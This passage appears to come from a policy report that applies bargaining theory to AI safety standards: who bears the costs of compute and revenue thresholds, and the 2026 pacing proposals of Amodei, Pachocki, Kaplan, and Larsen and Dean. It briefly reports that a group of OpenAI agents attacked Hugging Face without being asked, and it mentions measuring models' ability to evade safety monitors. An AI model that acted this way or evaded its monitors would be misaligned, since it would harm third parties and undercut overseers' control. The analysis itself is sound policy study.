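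In another version of the model, each state knows what it loses each year without an agreement but not what the other state loses. These losses range from 1 to 2, and the winner gains 1 a year more than the loser. With *r* at 0.1, a state that loses 2 a year concedes immediately, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for about 17. A state proves that it can manage without a deal by holding out. A developer could say that it does not need a shared standard, but its rivals would have more reason to believe it after it had refused one for a long time at a loss.

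### How well does the evidence fit?

Fearon's main historical example is the nuclear arms race. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and the United States did not negotiate seriously over arms control. In the early 1960s, satellites made it possible to count missiles. In the later talks that led to the first SALT agreement, the main obstacle was disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. Fearon's model predicts this kind of dispute over terms when enforcement becomes possible.

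But poor monitoring does not fully explain the earlier failure. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the cost of the race until the other side gave in. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had earlier concluded from the same record that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. If so, there was no agreement to bargain over. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because someone who expects a much better deal later will also reject every deal available now.

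The Uruguay Round of world trade negotiations is a less ambiguous case. The United States and the European Community let three deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Both expected the eventual agreement to bind them, so they had reason to care about its terms.

Fearon did not test the effect of patience systematically, because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future. Instead, he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last. States often take years to agree on borders, which they expect to be permanent, but quickly arrange joint action to steady a currency. Civil wars, whose settlements would also have to last, tend to be long too, but this may be because the parties can't trust each other to honour a settlement.

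The model's conclusions also depend on its assumption that only two deals are possible. If the parties know each other's payoffs and can offer any division, the standard theory predicts immediate agreement. If they have private information, greater patience can lead to longer or shorter delays, depending on the equilibrium. Developers could combine some of A's tests with a shorter version of B's pause, so they are not obviously limited to X or Y. But Fearon points out that leaders may find it hard to make new offers because they must first win over their own officials and interest groups. A company whose board has approved one public position may have the same difficulty. Technical complexity and scientific disagreement can also prolong talks, even when no one is holding out for a better deal.

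Adding parties may shorten the wait for a deal, because the others can agree without the one holding out. During negotiations over the Single European Act, a treaty to complete the European Community's internal market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a separate free trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. The risk of exclusion, like impatience, pushes a party to settle sooner, but it puts little pressure on a party that the others can't do without. A pacing agreement that left out a leading developer might be worth little to the rest, so that developer could hold out more safely than a small one.

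### Does power choose the terms?

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that scholars of international cooperation had paid too much attention to information and monitoring, and too little to power. He used the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In the running example, every division that adds up to 6 is on the frontier. Having no shared standard gives both developers 0, which is inside it. Institutions can help the parties reach the frontier, but moving along it always hurts one of them.

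Krasner compared four areas of global communications. In two, broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They created no regime (a shared set of principles, rules and procedures), and the stronger states did as they pleased. Weaker parties could still resist a little. The Soviet Union, for example, began jamming Western radio broadcasts in 1948, though *Jamming and the Law of International Communications* notes that jamming seldom worked completely.

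In the other two areas, the radio spectrum and telecommunications, states needed to coordinate and power was more even, so they did create regimes. These caused little conflict at first, because states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. Conflict over the terms grew from the 1970s for the spectrum and from the 1980s for telecommunications, as new technologies changed what some states wanted and how well they could manage alone. Krasner concluded that states' relative bargaining power largely determined the results.

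The history of INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation, shows how an outside option can appear. According to Marcellus Snow, its members originally gave it the exclusive right to run the global commercial satellite system, and in the mid-1960s nobody else was likely to compete. About five years later, Canada had its own domestic system, Indonesia was designing one, and European and Arab states were considering regional ones. When the members renegotiated their agreements, the most controversial issue was whether to allow separate systems. In Nash's terms, some members' disagreement payoffs had risen, so they had reason to ask for better terms.

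Bargaining power can also come from moving first. If A can irrevocably adopt X before B chooses, B gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing. A then gets its preferred standard even if its outside option is no better than B's and X is no more obvious a choice than Y.

Sebenius accepted that states had fought over distribution in telecommunications, but called the claim that the results lay on the Pareto frontier "extremely strong". Proving it would require showing that no other arrangement would have been better for everyone, and the new regimes looked inefficient. Jamming is also hard to place on the frontier, since one side pays to send a signal that the other pays to drown out. Power may therefore influence who gets more without ensuring that the parties get all they could. Side payments could also separate the choice of a standard from the division of its benefits, so a powerful party might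 take a larger share without getting the standard it prefers.

Krasner and the scholars he criticised differ partly in emphasis. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, notes that Krasner himself thought his argument logically consistent with theirs. States still need institutions to reach the frontier, and Krasner agreed that everyone would have been worse off without the regimes for the spectrum and telecommunications. For AI developers, his argument implies that the terms of a shared standard will favour those who can most easily do without it, and will come under pressure when new technology changes which developers those are.

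### Why conflict makes it harder to share information

So far we have assumed that A and B know what each standard is worth. In practice they may not know whether tests or a pause would do more for safety, and each may have evidence that the other lacks. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, studied players who are unsure whether they want the same option or different ones. Each has some information about this and can send the other a message that binds nobody and doesn't itself change the payoffs. Morrow found that they can solve the problem of sharing information or the problem of distribution, but not both.

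A simpler example shows why. Suppose three situations are equally likely, and only B knows which is true. In the first, tests work better, so X gives each developer 4 and Y gives each 2. In the second, a pause works better, so X gives each 2 and Y gives each 4. In the third, the two standards work equally well, and A and B have their usual conflict over which to adopt. In all three, both get nothing if they adopt different standards.

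The developers would like B to report honestly, choose the better standard if there is one, and toss a coin if there isn't. But when the standards work equally well, an honest B gets 3 on average from the coin toss. By claiming that a pause works better, B gets Y and a payoff of 4. A can't detect the lie, so this fair arrangement breaks down. The average payoffs from it and from two workable alternatives are:

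| Arrangement | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Would B follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reports honestly, and a coin settles any conflict | 3.67 | 3.67 | No |
| A coin always decides | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| B chooses, and A follows | 3.33 | 4 | Yes |

Always tossing a coin is fair but ignores what B knows. Letting B choose uses that knowledge but gives B its way in every conflict. Even so, A does better by following B than by insisting on the coin, so an arrangement that looks like domination may be in the follower's interest. Morrow found that such leadership solutions always exist, and that a follower obeys because obeying benefits it immediately. In his model the follower also has private information, and it can protect itself by withholding it from the leader.

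This makes developers' technical arguments harder to judge. A developer with many testers may sincerely believe that tests work best, and may be right, but it would have a reason to say so either way. Evidence that outsiders can check for themselves would avoid this problem because it does not depend on anyone's honesty.

Handing the decision to a joint body may not help. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* models states that use costly signals to tell each other what they want. The states exaggerate to pull the common policy towards their own preferences, and do so more if an international organisation will make the decision. Delegation improves coordination, but the losses from signalling can outweigh this benefit. States in the model therefore delegate only if their preferences are fairly similar and they are not very uncertain about one another's. Developers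 could likewise exaggerate their costs to an industry body that relied on their reports to set an AI standard.

### When a focal point can still settle a bargain

Nash's bargaining solution gives a single answer because it assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and accept the same conditions. Real negotiators often face a range of terms that both would accept, and something has to make them settle on one.

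The war of attrition shows how a focal point could do this. Besides the equilibrium with delays, it has one in which B concedes at once because it expects A never to give in, and another in which A concedes at once. If X were the obvious outcome, B would concede immediately and get 2/*r*, the same as it could expect from an evenly matched standoff, while A would get 4/*r* instead of 2/*r*. An obvious compromise that gave each developer 3 a year would leave both better off than the standoff would.

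A focal point can work only if both sides prefer it to their outside options. If A would get 1 a year alone, it might accept an equal split rather than hold out for another half a unit. If A would get 3.5 alone, it would reject an equal split, however natural the split looked. Uncertainty about outside options also makes agreement harder. When A refuses a compromise, B can't tell whether A has a good outside option or is bluffing.

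Both sides must also recognise the same focal point. If A thinks the obvious rule is equal tests and B thinks it is equal costs, each has a principle to defend and may hold out longer. Fearon suggests that lasting institutions can reduce this problem. When the same parties negotiate repeatedly within one framework, earlier settlements become precedents, and the framework's legitimacy can strengthen them. Developers negotiating their first shared standard would have few precedents of their own, though they might borrow some from other industries.

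Schelling's last-moment argument applies only if the deadline holds, and negotiators can't easily set such a deadline themselves. Fearon notes that in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, deadlines the negotiators set did little to draw out final offers. The decisive concessions came in 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress was due to expire. Developers with an obvious compromise available might likewise adopt it only when an outside deadline, such as the date a law would impose a different rule, made further waiting pointless.

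## Why does the same rule cost some AI developers more than others?

Standard X suits developer A because A already employs testers, and standard Y suits developer B because B can tolerate a delay. Real developers also train their models differently, and some have far more revenue than others, are months ahead, or let anyone download their models. A rule with the same wording and threshold for everyone therefore costs them different amounts. Economists use the term "incidence" for how such a cost is actually divided among the parties.

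### Where the differences come from

Some costs of a safety rule hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer must pay for ten outside evaluators at $400,000 a year each, which is about what Anthropic advertises for entry-level staff, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The annual bill of $4 million is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year, 0.8% for one that takes in $500 million and 20% for one that takes in $20 million.

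Delay costs a leading developer more than its followers when the rule lets them catch up, but a waiting period that is the same for everyone tends to preserve the lead. Suppose A finishes a new model 60 days before B and earns an extra $10 million a day until B catches up, or $600 million in all. If the rule makes each developer wait 90 days after finishing, both release later, but A is still 60 days ahead and keeps its $600 million. If the rule instead forbids anyone to release such a capable model before a fixed date, and both are ready by then, A loses the whole $600 million.

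The same rule can also affect developers differently because they train their models differently. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Suppose developers A and B build equally capable models, each using 100 units of computing power. A spends 80 units on pretraining and 20 on reinforcement learning, while B spends 40 and 60. A cap of 50 units on pretraining would block only A's training run, and a cap of 50 on reinforcement learning would block only B's.

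The last difference is between closed and open release. A closed developer runs its model on its own computers and can screen every request. An open developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and other people run their own copies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 4% of its compute for programs that check for misuse. If a rule required such checks on all use, a closed developer that already ran them would comply, but an open developer could not comply without changing how it releases models. A rule that let outsiders inspect every model's weights would burden the closed developer more, because the open developer has already published its weights.

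### Raising rivals' costs

A company might support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a rival leaves the market. Predatory pricing loses money at once and pays off only if the rival leaves. Raising a rival's costs can pay off immediately, even if the rival stays, because a rival with higher costs produces less or charges more.

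Suppose developer A sells 100 units at $10 each, at a cost of $6 per unit, for a profit of $400. A safety rule then adds $1 to A's unit cost and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up to $12 and A still sells 100 units, A's profit rises to $500. If the price rises only to $10.50, A's profit falls to $350. With sales unchanged, A gains only if the price rises by more than the $1 added to its own unit cost, even though the rule raises its rivals' costs more.

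One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which raises costs most for the companies that use the most labour. Oliver Williamson had earlier analysed a lawsuit alleging that large, mechanised American coal mines used a common wage in this way against smaller ones. For an AI developer, the strategy's success would depend on which competitors are outside the rule. If a foreign company offers a similar model for free, the price can't rise much, and A pays the extra dollar itself. A developer with this motive would therefore want the rule to cover every serious competitor. A developer that cared only about safety would want the same, so wanting broad coverage is weak evidence of motive.

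The best-studied recent case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU residents. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

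Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The effect on apps was larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

These findings show that a rule with the same text for everyone can favour large companies even if nobody designed it to. They don't show that Google wanted the law. They are also an imperfect guide to AI rules, because the privacy law applies to companies of almost every size, while lawmakers writing AI safety laws have mostly tried to exempt small companies.

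### Whom the AI laws cover

Lawmakers have mainly used two thresholds, one for the compute used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, and one for the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heavier duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold.

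| Law | Developers with the main duties | Examples of those duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
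| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Those whose model took over 10²⁵ operations to train, whatever their revenue | Test the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |

The EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the threshold, and the European Commission can add models that are below it.

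A revenue threshold can exempt the smallest developers, for whom a fixed compliance cost would take the largest share of revenue, but the companies just above it then bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. If the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, a developer with $499 million in revenue avoids them, one with $501 million pays about 2% of its revenue, and one with $40 billion pays 0.025%. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as protection for smaller companies, but that start-ups dispute whether the thresholds free them from higher compliance burdens.

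Compute thresholds favour developers that train efficiently. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Suppose developer A trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and developer B needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ to reach the same capability. Both models exceed the EU threshold, but only B's exceeds California's, though the two are equally dangerous. A would still count as a frontier developer in California if it had trained another model above the state's threshold, but the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to this one.

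### Three ways to slow down

The laws above mainly require developers to test, publish and report. Pacing goes further by deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

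The policy analyst Anton Leicht divides pacing proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit restricts the resources developers can use for research, such as compute. A safety gate stops them at some level of capability until they meet a safety condition. A speed limit sets a minimum time for each step. The main proposals of late 2026 include one of each, and they would not slow the same developers first.

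### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group with similar motives could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

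Amodei's first step was embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee and who check that a developer follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The technical case for them is that any other promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can verify it. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

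Evaluators need not slow anyone's research, but they cost money and see trade secrets. Anthropic adopted them voluntarily, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says they have begun work. A law requiring them would therefore add little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of a rival that had not started. Salop and Scheffman's theory would lead one to look for this pattern, but it also occurs whenever a company tries out a good practice before asking for a law.

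Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period before a model with significantly greater capabilities can be used to help develop later frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. AI-assisted research ranges from writing routine code to building a successor without human involvement. The technical argument for a waiting period is that it slows the cycle of models helping to build their successors without requiring regulators to decide exactly where in that range the danger starts.

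The developer that improves its models fastest would lose most. Suppose A produces a much better model every 120 days and B every 240 days. If each must wait 60 days before using a new model for research, A goes without its best model half the time and B a quarter of the time. With a 14-day wait, those shares fall to about 12% and 6%. Each can still use its previous model during the wait, so the loss also depends on how much better the new one is.

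If "significantly greater" means greater than the developer's own earlier models, every frontier developer will have to wait in turn, but if it means greater than any model in the world, only the leader will. In that case, followers could catch up during each wait, at least until one of them took the lead.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the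 delay. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low.

### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a safety gate that uses pretraining loss. This loss is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and it is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, the loss could warn of new abilities before anyone knew what to test for.

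Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's measure fell to about 0.68–0.70, and expected existing methods for checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, they might first need to replace the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

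How soon such a limit would stop OpenAI depends on how fast its loss is falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit 0.1 below OpenAI's current level would be about four and a half years away at the old rate, but is about eight months away at the new one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the loss fell faster because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent rate may not last, in which case the limit is more than eight months away.

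Whether OpenAI or Anthropic would reach the limit first depends on how people measure the loss. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers report the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.90 per token. The other divides it into 1,300, so its loss is about 0.69. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model but not the first.

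Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit based on loss per token would make Anthropic look much closer to the limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly answered that the company was not proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Measuring loss per character instead would remove this particular problem. Davidmanheim still thought that a proposal made in good faith should not leave it to rivals to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

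The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI chose a measure that would hurt a rival. Against this, Pachocki's essay listed the difficulty of comparing developers as a problem and acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer view of its position. OpenAI's loss was falling fast, so a limit could soon have stopped OpenAI too. On the other hand, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. OpenAI would therefore have given up little by accepting such a limit in those years, and it knows how to make progress under one.

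### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, and developers can change the number by changing how they train or evaluate. A limit would also give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe.

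Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as combining many tests into one scale. Faisal reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

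The first three models have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, with a smaller spread in scores (130, 133 and 140).

Anthropic produced these scores itself, but they are close to Epoch AI's public scores of about 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. The comparison is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of Anthropic's choice of index.

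The figures show that a loss limit alone would burden developers that rely on pretraining more than equally capable ones that rely on reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the limit would be useless. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that it would miss other advances, and suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to reach superhuman AI research through further training. But they think this makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful, and that developers could add other limits later. Pachocki had also mentioned advances outside pretraining as a difficulty and asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

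Larsen and colleagues worry more about two other problems. The first is that developers could cheat. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would give it an infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. The second is that developers could keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. When the limit rose, the developer with the most unused discoveries would jump ahead, so a rule that had held everyone at the same level could end up favouring the company with the strongest research staff.

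Kaplan proposed watching three things instead of loss alone: general capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Any limit on capability would first stop the developer with the most capable model. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, argues that the rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, and that Anthropic is now the frontier. If so, Kaplan's measures would probably slow Anthropic first, which is not what one would expect if the company simply wanted a rule that burdened its rivals.

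### Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, proposed an input limit, a cap on the share of each company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Each company would record what it used its compute for, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

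Their technical argument is that a real slowdown has to reduce the inputs to AI development or make developers use them less efficiently. Companies can measure one of those inputs, compute. Promises about other inputs also need compute records, because without them a company could break its promise on some of its computers and hide that work. A company could use the compute taken from capabilities research to serve customers or do safety research instead of leaving it idle.

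In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters. A company that used most of its compute to serve customers would lose less. The cap would therefore be hardest on young companies and on those that put research before sales.

The cap would also increase a large company's advantage in some cases. Suppose A has a million chips and uses 40% of them for capabilities research, while B has 200,000 and uses 80%.

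| | Research chips before the cap | Research chips under a 15% cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 400,000 | 150,000 | 62.5% |
| Developer B | 160,000 | 30,000 | 81.25% |

Before the cap, A has two and a half times as many research chips as B, and afterwards it has five times as many. Both companies follow the same percentage, which lets the one with more chips keep more of them. A cap on the number of chips would instead bring A and B level, and A would lose much more. It would also favour whichever company had the more efficient methods.

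The burden on each company would depend largely on what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that this is hard to define crisply. A company whose safety research involves training better models would have to count it, while one that studied finished models might not. A longer version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from their non-capabilities work in each disclosure. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could limit the error to around 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

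Larsen and Dean, unlike Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, don't work for a frontier developer, so it is harder to argue that they made their proposal for its effect on the market. The proposal would still benefit some developers and hurt others.

### Does pacing favour the leader?

Karpf's main charge is that Amodei's plan "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and that Anthropic will revise them if they hinder the company. Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially when Amodei wrote the first essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that he wants the government to require what Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks the industry should not design its own regulation.

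The charge fits embedded evaluators better than some of the other proposals, because Anthropic had already accepted the evaluators' cost. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. If they earn much less than the company's staff, they will want jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He argues that bank supervisors work because the government requires them. Amodei asks governments to require evaluators, so this objection applies mainly to the voluntary version.

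The charge applies less well to the waiting period, because a leader whose research depends heavily on its newest models would lose the most research time. But if every developer waited equally long and their order stayed the same, the leader would keep its place with less fear of being suddenly overtaken. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A follower could reasonably object to a rule that helped the leader stay ahead, even if it slowed the leader more in absolute terms.

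Amodei has answered some of these criticisms. He acknowledges that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, though he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed, and doubts that racing ahead to set an example is worthwhile if the example is inadequate. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably have asked for a law that blocked stricter state rules and limited its liability.

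Anthropic's actions so far are weaker evidence than they may appear. If Lifland is right, the six-week delay sets the company back by only a few days of progress. Even a purely self-interested company might accept that in exchange for a good reputation or influence over a future law. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept a long waiting period while a rival without one overtook it.

Support from outsiders also matters somewhat. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and his main complaint is that Amodei's plan is too weak. According to Karpf, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the first essay, although they lead rival companies. But they may have expected to influence the details, and praising a general plan did not commit either of them to a particular limit.

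### What the rivals did sign

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

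The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no limit on compute, loss or capability, and requires no waiting period. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch. Basu reports that Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

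Six weeks later, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

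The Accord's vagueness probably helped it win signatures, because a company can't easily work out how much a promise to set standards later will burden it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had opposed one pace for the whole industry and Musk had been wary of a joint body, but neither had to give up his position to sign. By contrast, Pachocki's limit came with a measure and a rough number, so companies could work out the burden. It drew a complaint about tokens on the day it appeared and a detailed rebuttal from Anthropic within two weeks.

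But vagueness did not get everyone to sign. Google and Meta accepted the Accord but stayed out of the Paris Call, though both were vague. The president's personal involvement may explain the difference, or American companies may have been reluctant to join a text that their government had not signed. It may also matter more that the Accord required little of companies than that it was vague. A precise rule that asked each company to do what it already did might have been just as easy to sign.

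Fearon links hard bargaining to the expectation that an agreement will be enforced, which suggests another reason for caution. If six rivals signed an agreement without much visible bargaining, perhaps none of them expects to be constrained by it.

A vague agreement can still affect later bargaining over a precise one. Suppose A and B have publicly promised to adopt a common standard, and each would lose 1 unit from embarrassment if they failed to. Nash's solution still gives each of them 3 units out of 6, but both have more to lose from failure. If A would instead lose 2 units and B nothing, the solution gives A only 2 units and B 4. The developer that has campaigned hardest for a shared standard may therefore have to accept worse terms to get one.

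The Accord has deferred the dispute over terms to the companies' regular meetings. Altman has already cited their promise to set standards as a reason to discuss limits on perplexity, and Anthropic could cite it to argue for a waiting period.

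## Can a rule with unequal costs enforce itself?

The Accord's signatories may eventually agree on a waiting period or a limit on perplexity. Unless a government punishes breaches, the agreement would have to be self-enforcing. Patience, monitoring and the number of developers affect whether it is, but the rule holds only if the developer with the most to gain from a breach chooses to comply.

### The condition for two developers

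Suppose developers A and B have agreed to run the same safety tests every year. Each developer's tests reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both, and that reduction is worth 4 a year to each. Testing costs A 5 a year and B 7. If both comply, A gets 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 and B gets 4 + 4 − 7 = 1. If neither complies, both get 0. A developer that skips its tests while the other complies gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer's own tests cost it more than it gains from them.

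Now suppose both comply until one of them skips its tests, after which neither ever tests again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 unit received next year. For B, complying forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, while a breach is worth 4 now and nothing later. B does at least as well by complying if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 4, which requires a discount factor of at least 3/4. A gets 3 a year from complying, so it needs a discount factor of only 1/4.

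More generally, let *b* be the benefit each developer gets from one developer's compliance, and *c* the cost of complying. Complying is worth (2*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) and a breach is worth *b*, so a developer does at least as well by complying if δ is at least (*c* − *b*)/*b*.

If both developers have a discount factor of 0.6, A would comply forever, but B would not. A can work this out, so it has no reason to comply either. The rule fails even though both would be better off if it held.

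A can prevent this by taking on some of B's cost. If A pays B 1 unit at the end of each year in which both have complied, each gets 2 a year from complying and 4 from a breach. Both then need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and the rule holds. A gives up a third of its yearly gain, but without the payment it would get nothing. If the discount factor is below 1/2, no division of the total cost of 12 will work, because any payment that makes complying easier for one developer makes it harder for the other.

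Faster detection and more patience also make B more likely to comply, but Fearon showed that patience can prolong the bargaining over which rule to adopt.

None of this applies once both developers use standard X, because B would immediately lose by leaving it. B will therefore comply even if it does not care about the future and A makes no threats. B may resent that A gets 4, but that does not make leaving more attractive. An unequal standard can be stable when the developers benefit from using the same standard, though it can be fragile when the benefit depends on each developer's restraint.

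Real rules may combine the two. Suppose customers notice when a developer abandons the common tests, and the developer's payoff immediately falls by 3. A breach is then worth only 1 to B, the same as complying, so B needs no patience to comply. But this works only for breaches customers can see.

### Missed breaches, newcomers and a leader close to winning

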